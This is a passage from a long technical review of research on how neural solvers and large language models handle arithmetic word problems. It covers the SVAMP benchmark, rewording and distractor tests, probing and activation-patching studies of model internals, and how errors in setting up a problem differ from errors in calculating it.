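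This model, which ignores word order, got 77.9% on MAWPS, only 11 points below the best solver. On the more varied ASDiv-A, it got 51.2%, 31 points below the best solver.

The model is also unusually easy to inspect. Each vector contains information about only one word, so the model's attention shows which word mattered. Patel and colleagues found that the model usually attended to a single word, regardless of the context.

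In one example from Patel and colleagues, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, and the question is how many letters he delivers. The model put all its attention on "every" and correctly produced 3 × 8. They then changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all, still 3 at every house, and asked how many houses he visits. The model still attended to "every" and multiplied, giving 3 × 24 = 72 houses instead of 8. In another example, a box holds 10 apples, 6 of them red and the rest green. The model correctly subtracted to find the number of green apples. After they added that "each apple" is either red or green, the model divided 10 by 6 and got 1.67 green apples.

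Some of the model's other mistakes suggest that it still had access to the order of the numbers. When Joey had 9 pens and used 4, it produced 9 − 4. When the problem mentioned the 4 used pens first, it produced 4 − 9. The model seems to subtract the second number from the first, which the numbered placeholders from number mapping would make possible. This rule would work much of the time because school problems often mention the starting amount first.

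Patel and colleagues write that even such a brittle model can score well, which makes the datasets unreliable, but they don't claim that every solver trained on them works this way.

There is evidence that better solvers depend on word order. Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2022), in *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect*, randomly reordered the words in the test problems. Graph2Tree's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 39.3% on MAWPS and from 82.7% to 34.6% on ASDiv-A. They call this a relatively moderate drop, which seems wrong, since the solver lost more than half its score. But they also suggest that the solvers look for a short stretch of text containing keywords and numbers. Scrambling the words would break up such stretches, so a solver could depend on word order and still use a heuristic only slightly better than the order-blind model's.

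### Building SVAMP

These experiments mostly reveal weaknesses in the datasets. To learn about the solvers, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a set of problems intended to make shallow heuristics fail.

Patel and colleagues started from ASDiv-A, partly because solvers trained on it did better on MAWPS than solvers trained on MAWPS did on ASDiv-A. They kept problems with one operation and at most 40 words, sorted them by type, and grouped similar ones using RoBERTa's sentence vectors. They used the most central problem in each group as a seed, which gave 100 seeds. They then varied the seeds by hand in three ways, often combining several changes in one problem.

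| Type of variation | Original | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity: a new question about the same story | Allan brings 2 balloons and Jake brings 4. How many do they have? (2 + 4) | How many more does Jake have than Allan? (4 − 2) |
| Reasoning ability: a small change in the facts that changes the equation | Each glass of juice takes 2 oranges. How many oranges do 6 glasses take? (2 × 6) | How many glasses can he make from 12 oranges? (12 / 2) |
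| Structural invariance: different text, same equation | Matthew has 27 crackers and shares them equally among 9 friends. How many does each get? (27 / 9) | Matthew shares his crackers equally among 9 friends. If he had 27, how many does each get? (27 / 9) |

This produced 1,098 problems. Patel and colleagues discarded 98 that needed more than two operations, since ASDiv-A has none of those, and asked an outside volunteer to check the rest for grammar and logic. They did not choose problems based on whether a particular solver got them wrong, so the selection alone does not explain low scores on SVAMP.

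SVAMP's equations are about as long as those in ASDiv-A, averaging 1.24 operations against 1.23. Its vocabulary is less varied, as expected from a thousand problems based on a hundred stories. If the solvers worked out how the quantities relate, SVAMP should be about as easy for them as ASDiv-A.

### What the solvers get wrong

It turned out to be much harder. Patel and colleagues trained the solvers on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together and tested them on SVAMP, with these results in percent:

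| Solver | From scratch | With RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 18.4 | 38.9 |
| Recurrent network | 24.2 | 40.3 |
| GTS | 30.8 | 41.0 |
| Graph2Tree | 36.5 | 43.8 |

RoBERTa embeddings help every solver, especially those with the least built-in structure. The Transformer gains 20.5 points, while Graph2Tree gains only 7.3. Even so, no solver gets half the problems right. The model that ignores word order gets only 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always giving the most common template, so single keywords are of little use on SVAMP.

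Patel and colleagues also report how Graph2Tree's score changes when they leave out each type of variation, so we can calculate its accuracy on the omitted problems. For example, Graph2Tree answered 438 problems correctly on the full set. Without the 462 question-sensitivity problems, its accuracy on the other 538 is 57.5%, or about 309 correct answers. It therefore solved about 129 of the 462, or 28%. The next table gives the calculated accuracy for each category. The categories overlap because many problems combine several changes.

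| Variation | Problems | Graph2Tree's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity (all) | 462 | 28 |
| Reasoning ability (all) | 649 | 46 |
| Reasoning ability: known and unknown quantities swapped | 255 | 74 |
| Structural invariance (all) | 467 | 39 |
| Structural invariance: distractor added | 281 | 26 |
| Structural invariance: phrases reordered | 152 | 62 |

Graph2Tree does best when the known and unknown quantities trade places, as in the problem about orange juice. Patel and colleagues point out that this swap usually produces a problem that looks just like an ordinary ASDiv-A problem. Reordering the phrases does less harm than one would expect if the solver relied on a fixed sentence structure. It struggles most with new questions about a familiar story and with irrelevant numbers.

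Graph2Tree also keeps most of its accuracy on SVAMP when the questions are deleted. It drops from 43.8% to 30.8%, which is 70% of its original score, compared with 78% on ASDiv-A. Nearly half of SVAMP's problems involve a changed question, so a solver that made good use of the question should lose much more on SVAMP than on ASDiv-A.

When a SVAMP problem contains two numbers, Graph2Tree gets 78.3% right, but with three numbers it gets only 25.4%. Irrelevant numbers probably also explain much of this drop. Part of it is expected because two numbers allow only six equations with one operation (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), while three numbers allow 18, plus all the equations with two operations. But on ASDiv-A, where the number of possible equations grows in the same way, accuracy falls only from 93.3% to 59.0%.

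The difference may lie in how many of a problem's numbers a solver should use. In *Math Word Problem Solving by Generating Linguistic Variants of Problem Statements*, Raiyan, Faiyaz and colleagues (2023) found that MAWPS problems have an average of 2.57 numbers in the text and 2.59 in the equation (some equations need constants that the text leaves out). SVAMP problems average 2.81 in the text but only 2.23 in the equation. A solver trained largely on MAWPS may therefore learn to put every number into the equation. In one SVAMP problem, a mother buys 34 trousers and 57 packages of 53 white T-shirts, and Graph2Tree wrongly computes the number of T-shirts as (53 × 57) + 34.

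Other mistakes look more like reactions to single words or to the order of the numbers. When David does 44 push-ups, 9 more than Zachary, Graph2Tree adds 9 to 44 to get Zachary's total. When a school has 34 girls and 841 boys, it calculates how many more boys there are as 34 − 841. The order-blind model makes the same kinds of mistakes, and this similarity is better evidence that a real solver uses shallow heuristics than the order-blind model's score is.

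Such a solver may still be able to learn something better. Patel and colleagues also added SVAMP problems to the training data and tested the solvers on other SVAMP problems, keeping all variations of the same seed together so that no test problem had a close variant in training. With around 800 additional problems, the best solver's score rose by about 21 points to about 65%, which suggests that the original training data had limited the solvers more than their design had. The solvers may also have learned the habits of SVAMP's writers, such as often including irrelevant numbers. Even so, 65% is far below the 82.2% that Graph2Tree gets on ASDiv-A.

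### Rewording the problem

SVAMP changes the equation in many of its problems. Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) ran a simpler test in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*. They changed only the wording of a problem and checked whether the solver still gave the same equation.

One way to reword a problem is to move the question to the front and connect it to the story with a phrase such as "given that". In one example, Tim has 5 books and Mike has 7, and the question is how many they have together. Moving the question to the front changed the solver's equation from 5 + 7 to 5 × 7. In a second method, a paraphrasing model writes up to seven new versions of each sentence. A filter removes versions that attach a number to the wrong person or thing, and a program then works through the possible combinations of the remaining sentences until it finds one that the solver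 gets wrong.

The table gives Graph2Tree's accuracy in percent. The solver in the middle column learned its word vectors from scratch. Kumar and colleagues report that BERT embeddings raised accuracy on the original problems by about five points.

| Test problems | From scratch | With BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS, original | 83.7 | About 5 points higher |
| MAWPS, question first | 35.6 | 65.6 |
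| MAWPS, paraphrased | 25.5 | 45.5 |
| ASDiv-A, original | 77.4 | About 5 points higher |
| ASDiv-A, question first | 33.5 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv-A, paraphrased | 23.8 | 42.6 |

BERT embeddings recover about 30 points of accuracy when the question comes first and about 20 when the sentences are paraphrased. This is probably because BERT has learned from general text that a sentence means much the same wherever it appears, while a solver trained from scratch has had few training examples that start with the question. BERT's benefit may be smaller than these gains suggest, because the caption above the scores could mean that the BERT versions were also trained on reworded problems. Without BERT, such training raised Graph2Tree's accuracy on MAWPS to 54.9% with the question first and 42.3% with paraphrases.

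The paraphrase scores understate a solver's accuracy on a typical paraphrase, because the solver fails a problem if it gets even one version wrong. With seven paraphrases plus the original for each sentence, a problem with two sentences and a question has up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 versions. Graph2Tree's 25.5% is the share of problems it solves in every version tried. The question-first test has only one version of each problem, so it is the better guide to everyday reliability. Putting the question first still cuts accuracy by more than half for the solver without BERT.

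Some of the reworded problems may also have changed in meaning. Kumar and colleagues asked three people to rate them, and the raters judged that only 85.7% of those from MAWPS and 86.2% of those from ASDiv-A still led to the same equation. On the remaining problems, roughly one in seven, a solver may have been marked wrong for correctly reading a changed problem. Kumar and colleagues say they removed invalid examples by hand, but not whether the ratings came before or after this. Even if all the doubtful problems are counted as solved, Graph2Tree's accuracy on paraphrased MAWPS problems rises only from 25.5% to about 40%, so bad paraphrases can't explain most of the drop.

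### Training on more varied problems

If solvers fail because their training data is too uniform, more varied data should help. In *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect*, Kumar and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, creating new training examples by altering existing ones. A program paraphrased each question and then changed the rest of the problem, for example by translating the text into Russian and back, or through German and French, or by replacing names and other words. For each problem, it selected the version that stayed closest to the original in meaning while being hardest for an existing solver. This added about 12,000 problems to the 3,600 in MAWPS and ASDiv-A.

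Augmentation raised the accuracy of Graph2Tree with BERT embeddings from 88.7% to 93.5% on MAWPS and from 82.7% to 86.3% on ASDiv-A, but only from 41.2% to 43.8% on SVAMP. It eliminated over 40% of the errors on MAWPS and about 4% of those on SVAMP.

This is probably because every new problem had the same equation as the original. A solver can learn from such examples that "rumble game" may replace "dodgeball game", but not that a small change in the question may turn an addition into a subtraction. Patel and colleagues gained about 21 points from roughly 800 problems that included such changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their additional problems came from the same people as the test problems, but the difference is large.

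The quality of the new data may also have mattered, since raters found that about one altered problem in ten no longer matched its equation. Paraphrasing models often have trouble preserving quantities and the relations between them. *Data Augmentation with In-Context Learning and Comparative Evaluation* (2024) describes trying to avoid this by giving a larger model, Llama-7b, 15 sample problems and instructions to preserve both. Improvements in single answers can also be smaller than they seem. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, Destiny has 9 pieces of candy, eats 3 and receives 2 more. The solver's equation was (9 + 3 − 3) + 3 before augmentation and 9 + 3 − 2 afterwards, which is simpler but still wrong.

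A better pretrained model did more. Raiyan and colleagues trained a solver based on DeBERTa on MAWPS and ASDiv-A, the same two datasets that Patel and colleagues had used, and it got 63.5% on SVAMP. This is almost 20 points more than Graph2Tree with RoBERTa embeddings, and close to what the best of the older solvers achieved after training on SVAMP itself. (The Bengali study of word problems attributes this score to voting over rewritten problems, but Raiyan and colleagues list it for DeBERTa without voting.)

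On MAWPS, voting across 15 rewritten versions of each problem raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.0%. It helped more on ParaMAWPS, the researchers' own collection of 16,278 problems, where accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%. ParaMAWPS contains MAWPS along with variations that have reordered phrases, different names, distractors or a swapped unknown.

This gain is also indirect evidence that the solver does not always work out the relations between the quantities. If it did, it would give the same equations for every wording of a problem, and voting could not help. Larger models are also somewhat sensitive to wording. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) reports that paraphrasing a problem can make a large language model more or less likely to solve it, and uses selected paraphrases to improve results.

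In 2023, Raiyan and colleagues believed that fine-tuning small models was still the better approach, though this did not hold for long. GPT-3.5, which they prompted to give only the final number, scored 80.3% on MAWPS, ten points below their solver.

### SVAMP in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 the best large models made almost no mistakes on SVAMP. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested 24 models on a random selection of its problems after removing faulty ones. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini Thinking got all 273 remaining problems right. DeepSeek-R1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got one wrong. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering unless asked, was prompted to think step by step and missed six or seven, depending on the version. Gemini 1.5 Flash made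 the most mistakes and still got 95% right.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the dataset, starting with 300 problems. They discarded 27 that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to three more. One of the corrected problems begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The official answer was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. The models averaged 18.8 errors on the original 300 problems and 4.3 on the cleaned set, so about three quarters of their apparent failures came from flaws in the dataset.

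These flaws also lowered the fine-tuned solvers' scores, but not by much. If a tenth of SVAMP is faulty and Graph2Tree got all of those problems wrong, its 43.8% would correspond to about 49% on the sound problems. It would still miss about half of those problems, which are meant for children in fourth grade or below.

SVAMP is now too easy to rank the leading models usefully, and so are even much harder tests. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for more advanced school mathematics, is now archived. At its last update in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 96.4%. Researchers still use SVAMP in 2026, but for other purposes. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) uses it to check whether a method for adjusting a model's internal activations, developed on GSM8K, also works on other problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) uses it to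 test whether smaller models' confidence matches their accuracy. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) includes SVAMP questions, with their grammar corrected by GPT-5 mini, in a study of how models handle dialects.

A perfect score on SVAMP rules out the crude heuristics of the earlier solvers, at least on problems of this kind, but it doesn't rule out every reaction to a familiar story. Vendrow and colleagues gave the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem in which a school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and each bus seats 6. The model correctly calculated that 4,422 / 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. Problems about buses often require rounding up, so the model seems to have carried out a step that usually goes with the story, even though 737 was already a whole number. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the error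 was more common when the answer had few divisors, and it occurred 20% of the time in similar problems with a prime answer. Researchers have since tested large models more systematically by varying GSM8K problems, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the best-known of these tests, GSM-Symbolic.

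## What do the models represent internally when they solve a word problem?

SVAMP and the rewording tests evaluate only a solver's answers. Researchers have also examined the vectors that a network computes before producing an equation. These vectors should mostly reflect wording if the solver only reacts to wording. But if it works out how the quantities relate, part of the vectors should encode those relations, and changing that part should change the answer.

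### How to study a model's vectors

A Transformer processes text in layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. One can follow a problem through the network by comparing its vectors at different layers. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers compute it for pairs of problems, or check which problems form clusters. Neither method involves further training, so the structure they find comes from the network itself. But similarity mixes together everything a vector encodes. In *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), the vectors of large models were similar mainly when the texts shared a topic or a language, and logical structure became visible only in how the vectors changed along the text. Two problems can therefore have quite different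 vectors even if the model represents the same relation in both.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one specific fact from a network's vectors, such as whether the answer depends on a certain number, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why a high score is hard to interpret. The probe may have learned the task on its own, so researchers need to compare its accuracy with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer or probing a network with random weights. Even a probe that beats these baselines shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers deleted a property from a network's vectors, and the network's performance didn't necessarily drop much, although a probe had easily predicted the property.

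A low probe score is also hard to interpret. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested probes on a simple fact, a digit that appears in the question. He made ten copies of each question that differed only in this digit. At the last token before the answer, a probe that compared the copies identified the digit about 80% to 95% of the time in four language models. An ordinary probe, which looks at one question at a time, got 12% to 27%, where guessing gives 10%. The vector contained the digit, but the ordinary probe could hardly find it among everything else there. Even a color word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace at this position. A probe that seems to find a sum may therefore be picking up traces of the numbers being added.

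Activation patching avoids some of these limitations. Researchers run the network on two math problems, copy a vector from one run into the other, and let the network finish. If the answer changes as predicted, the network uses what the vector contains. Patching still doesn't reveal how the network arrived at that vector.

### Wording and templates in a BERT solver

In *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues used similarity and clustering to study a solver with a BERT encoder and a tree decoder, which they trained on Math23K and MathQA. BERT adds a special token to each text, and the decoder starts from that token's vector, which serves as a summary of the problem. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions and colored them by equation template. As training went on, problems with the same template formed clusters, which were clearer in the higher layers.

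To separate the effect of wording from that of the template, they collected 20 pairs of problems with similar wording but different templates, and 20 pairs with the same template but different stories. They averaged the vectors of all the words in each problem and computed the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer. From the lower layers to the higher ones, the pairs with similar wording became less alike, while the pairs with the same template became more alike. With only 20 pairs of each kind, a few unusual ones could shift the averages, but the result fits the plots, which cover many more problems.

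They also computed a center for each template by averaging the vectors of its problems. The further a problem was from its template's center, the less often the solver got it right.

One would expect most of this from any working solver of this design. The decoder builds the equation from the summary vector, so the encoder must arrange problems by template for the decoder to succeed, and a problem placed among those of another template will tend to get the wrong equation. A solver that multiplied whenever it found the word "every" would also have a neat multiplication cluster. The clusters show that the solver gradually turns wording into templates, but not which features of the text it uses.

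A template isn't quite the same as a relation between quantities. The template n1 − n2 fits both a story in which Jack gives away pens and one that compares his pens with Mary's. If the first story mentions the gift before the starting amount, the relation stays the same but the template becomes n2 − n1.

### Training the solver to tell templates apart

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the solver by making it separate the templates more clearly. Their method, contrastive learning, uses sets of three problems. In one of their examples, Larry has n1 cards and a hippopotamus eats n2 of them, so the template is n1 − n2. A positive example is a problem whose equation has the same structure, either as a whole or in one part. Frank, who earns n1 dollars, spends n2 and wants to know how many games he can buy at n3 dollars each, needs (n1 − n2) / n3, which contains Larry's subtraction. A negative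 example has an equation of the same size with different operators. The additional loss is:

L = Σ max(0, η + sim(e, e−) − sim(e, e+))

Here sim is cosine similarity, and e, e+ and e− are the decoder's vectors for the basic problem's equation, the matching part of the positive example, and the negative example. A set of three adds no loss once the positive example is more similar to the basic problem than the negative one is by at least η, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2. They trained the solver on this loss together with the usual one, then trained it again in the ordinary way.

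The table shows answer accuracy in percent. MathQA is an adapted version with fewer problems.

| Solver | Math23K, ordinary training | Math23K, contrastive | MathQA, ordinary training | MathQA, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one language | 82.4 | 83.2 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese and English | 80.5 | 83.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 |

The gain from 82.4% to 83.2% is only 8 of the 1,000 test problems and could easily be luck. It may also come partly from the second round of training, because the score after the first round was only 82.5%.

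The bilingual solver's gain of 34 problems on Math23K is harder to dismiss. In its training, each Chinese problem was paired with a positive example in English and a negative one in Chinese, so the solver couldn't use similar wording to tell which to pull closer and which to push away. The gain suggests that at least part of what it learned about templates doesn't depend on the words of either language. But ordinary training on both languages had left it about two points below the Chinese-only solver, so over half of the gain only made up for that deficit.

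Matching parts of equations also helped. When Li and colleagues accepted only positive examples with exactly the same template, the bilingual solver's score on Math23K fell from 83.9% to 82.3%. The solver seems to benefit from learning that Larry's subtraction can be one step in a longer problem.

These results put the solver between the two sides of the dispute, because it learns patterns, but ones abstract enough to cover many different stories. That isn't enough to call it reasoning, since Chang and colleagues' small models formed similar clusters through pattern matching alone. Li and colleagues also didn't test their solver on SVAMP, and a solver with clear clusters can still put an altered problem in the wrong one.

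### A small model that plans its solution

Clusters of templates reveal little about how a model handles a problem with many steps, some of them unnecessary. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using a model trained only on text they had made up.

Their program first chooses a set of quantities, such as the number of film studios at Riverview High and the number of backpacks in each studio. It then decides at random which quantities depend on which, and describes each dependency in a sentence. The sentences appear in random order, and some of the quantities aren't needed to answer the question. The training solutions compute only the necessary ones. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the solution computes X and Y but not E. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder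 after division by 23.

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on math word problems and their step-by-step solutions. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind, although none of them shared a solution outline with the training data. It also almost never computed an unnecessary quantity, so it must have some way to determine whether a quantity is needed before computing it.

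They used probes to look for this information. The table gives results for problems with 20 operations, five more than any in this model's training data.

| What the probe predicts | Where in the text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one quantity depends on another | Before the question | About 99 |
| Whether the answer depends on a quantity | After the question, before the solution | 98.7 |
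| Whether a quantity can be computed next | Before each step | 99.3 |
| Whether it is both necessary and ready to compute | Before each step | 99.2 |

Always answering "no" would score 83% in the first row and 92% in the last, so these two scores are less impressive than they look. But the probes also classified 99.5% and 96.5% of the "yes" cases correctly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out all the dependencies before it reaches the question, including those it will never need. Their method doesn't quite establish this, because they test for each quantity by appending its name to the problem, and the trained network processes that name before the probe reads the result. The network could be waiting until it sees the name to work out the dependency. Comparing it with a network with random weights doesn't rule this out, because a random network couldn't work out the dependency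 even after seeing the name.

The model's mistakes are better evidence that it plans. To get more unnecessary steps, Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in generated problems with different ones. In one such set, the probe classified 93.4% of all quantities correctly. But of the 332 quantities that the model went on to compute unnecessarily, the probe had classified 227 as necessary before the model wrote its first step. Similarly, the probe in the last row of the table was correct for only 52% of the quantities where a solution first went wrong. Ye and colleagues didn't alter the vectors to see whether the solutions changed, but it would be odd for the model's errors to match the probe's so often if the model didn't use this information.

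Planning also seems to take several layers. Lower layers mainly identified necessary quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, and higher layers identified more distant ones. On harder problems with 21 operations, a 4-layer network got 71.7% right, while a 20-layer network about half its size got 99.8%.

These findings show what a network like GPT-2 can learn, but not what GPT-2 itself has learned. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, and researchers then fine-tuned it on a limited number of word problems, often with misleading regularities. Ye and colleagues could generate as many problems as they needed, and keywords and familiar stories in those problems don't help predict the answer. Their problems also state most relations outright, in sentences such as "the number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", so the model rarely has to infer a relation from everyday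 words such as "gave", as it would in ordinary word problems. Ye and colleagues caution against applying their findings directly to large models such as GPT-4.

### Large pretrained models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find similar stages in models trained on ordinary text and use patching to check whether the models rely on what the vectors contain. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, answer simple problems without writing out any steps.

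Cheng and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a model's run on one word problem into its run on another. In one example, the first problem required 5 + 3 and the second 11 − 7. Copying the vector at layers 13 and 14 made the answer 18 more likely, which is 11 + 7, so the addition had carried over but not the numbers. From layer 15 on, the vector also contained the numbers, and the model increasingly answered 8. In another test, the first problem had letters instead of numbers. A vector from a problem with the answer x − y could make the model subtract in an unrelated story about 5 and 3, and prefer 2 to 8. This worked about equally well whether the two stories had similar or different wording.

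This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found in BERT's higher layers, and it also shows that the model uses the abstract operation. But it doesn't show how the model chose that operation. In Cheng and colleagues' illustrative example, "buys" indicates addition and "eats" indicates subtraction, so a keyword rule could produce the same vectors. The model was also much less reliable on harder problems. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with letters and asked for the formula alone, it got 45.7% right.

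*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) divides the process into finer stages in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. It uses similarity measurements, probes and patching on variants of GSM8K problems that share an outline but have different names and numbers. The table describes the vector at the position just before the answer.

| Layer | What changes |
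|---|---|
| 22 | Probe accuracy for names and objects falls from 78% to about chance, while operators become easier to read |
| 36 | Problems with different outlines become less similar to each other |
| 40 | Probe accuracy for the problem's numbers rises from chance to 77% |
| 80 | Probe accuracy for the final answer reaches 93% |

Qu and Gomes interpret this as removing the story, planning the operations, inserting the numbers and calculating. The changes detectable by probes appeared at the same layers on SVAMP, and two smaller models, from Google and Alibaba, went through the four stages in the same order. The evidence for planning comes from patching. They took problems with an extra step and replaced the vectors of the whole question with those from a version without that step. Up to layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 only about a fifth of the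 effect remained, presumably because the model had already extracted the operations it needed.

The findings about the other stages are tentative. The main layer analysis covers only the 24% of problems that the model solved without writing out steps. Merin's experiment also showed that an ordinary probe can miss information that is clearly present, so it is doubtful that the names are gone after layer 22.

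The stages can help explain failures. Qu and Gomes added distractors to the problems and traced the resulting errors to the planning stage, layers 23 to 36. They identified 297 attention heads (the units within a layer that move information between tokens) that seemed to be involved. Switching these off reduced accuracy on problems the model normally solves from 100% to 2%, while switching off as many random heads in other layers left it at 98%. Most of the errors caused by switching off the identified heads were wrong or missing operations. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that switching off any 297 heads in the planning layers would do similar damage. Doubling the output of the 134 identified heads that seemed to counteract the distractor corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of about as many random heads corrected 19%, so part of the improvement came from simply disturbing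 the model.

Errors are harder to locate in some models than in others. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied GSM8K problems that a model solved in the original version but not after a change of names or number format, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They replaced the vectors of the changed tokens with those from the original version, one layer at a time. This corrected 43 of 60 errors in Llama-3 8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Even if models share a sequence of stages, they don't necessarily fail in the same place. The errors also show that a model's answer can depend on details that an abstract representation of the problem should leave out.

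Another open question is when a model works out an intermediate result. Probes can find numerical results before a model writes them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that the vectors just before the answer to an addition problem were increasingly separated by the digits of the sum in deeper layers. But the model may not use a result that a probe can read. Merin tested two-step problems in which one equation gives b and a second uses b to get a. When the model answered directly, an ordinary probe could read b at the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy. Yet replacing all the vectors between b's equation and the token before the answer produced the answer for a different b in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, while replacing one of the original numbers at its own token did so in 88% to 90%. The model evidently didn't calculate b and carry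 it forward as a separate value, even though a probe could find it.

A model may also represent something without expressing it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used one set of probes to detect whether a math problem is solvable and another to detect whether the model would call it solvable. The two sets relied on largely different directions in the vectors.

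## Can pretrained models do the arithmetic itself?

The fine-tuned solvers left the arithmetic to a calculator, but a large language model that answers a word problem directly has to do it itself. A wrong answer may come from an error in the set-up or in the calculation, and a calculation error is not evidence that the model misinterpreted the problem.

### Setting up and calculating

To measure the two parts separately, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) gave 35 mostly small models the same problems as word problems and as purely mathematical questions (*Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*). They took 40 problems from GSM8K and 40 from ENEM, Brazil's college entrance exam. GPT-4 turned each word problem into a short program and then into a mathematical question, and the researchers checked the programs by hand.

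In one ENEM problem, a subway sells blue and red tickets in booklets of nine. Two blue booklets and one red booklet cost R$32.40, and the price of a blue ticket minus the price of a red one equals the price of a red one plus five cents. The problem asks for the price of a red booklet. The mathematical version asks for 9r, given that 18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05. The answer to both is R$6.30.

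| Problems | Accuracy in words (%) | Accuracy in mathematical form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| ENEM | 26.6 | 54.5 |

The models did much better when they were given equations instead of word problems. Calais and colleagues write that errors on a typical question are 2 to 7 times as common in the word form, but the averages in the table give a ratio of only about 1.6 for both exams. Many of these models also couldn't solve the equations they were given.

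Calais and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores, and found two factors for each exam. On ENEM, 85% of the mathematical questions depended mainly on an equation factor and 80% of the word questions mainly on a text factor. A small model specialized in mathematics, deepseek-math-7b-instruct, scored 8.5 on the equation factor and 0.8 on the text factor. But the two factors were strongly correlated, at 0.71 on ENEM and 0.79 on GSM8K, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate model, was strong in both.

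Cheng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K without letting them write intermediate steps, and found that calculation was the main obstacle. The models were better at giving the right expression for a problem than at evaluating a complete expression. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, for four models when they were allowed to use chain of thought. Its example is the problem about 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour.

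| Task | Expected answer | Gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the word problem | 10 | 62.8 |
| Evaluate 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 |
| Give the expression for the word problem | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Give it with letters instead of numbers | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

The two studies are compatible. Without written steps, a model has to evaluate an expression with several operations all at once. Writing down each intermediate result makes the calculation much easier, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are in setting up the problem. Calais and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompts helped more with the mathematical forms than with the word forms.

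Cheng and colleagues conclude that written steps do little to help a model set up a problem, but their results cast some doubt on the test with letters. Written steps raised Llama-3 8B's score on the word problems by 64.8 percentage points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them with written steps. Yet it gave the right formula in letters for at most about 57%. This couldn't happen if setting up the formula were simply the first half of solving the problem. Writing a whole solution as one formula is probably harder than working through it step by step, so the test with letters understates what the model can set up. Cheng and colleagues also consider it possible that the model saw some of the original problems in training.

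*Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses a related design. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on equations without explanations, then scores the model's output both by evaluating the equation with a program and by checking the answer the model calculated itself.

### How numbers enter a model

A language model receives numbers as tokens rather than as values. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own starting vector, or embedding. The model has no built-in information that "59" stands for a slightly smaller number than "60". It has to learn this from how people use the two in text.

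The tokenizers of BERT and GPT-2 build their vocabularies from frequent strings of characters, so common numbers get their own token and rarer ones are split irregularly. Such a tokenizer might keep 1500 whole but split 1503 into "150" and "3". Neighboring numbers can then have quite different tokens, and a token's position doesn't reliably show whether a digit stands for tens or units.

Newer tokenizers split numbers more consistently. Llama 3.1 8B gives each whole number up to 999 its own token, while Gemma 2 9B uses a separate token for each digit (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). GenBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on numerical problems, also uses digit tokens. Digit tokens represent all numbers in the same way, but the model then has to combine the digits into a value.

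Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, used probes to test how much information about a number's value the word vectors of that time contained. They trained each probe on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested it on the rest. One task was to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size, which random guessing gets right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in percent. GloVe has one fixed vector per word, and ELMo builds its vectors from characters.

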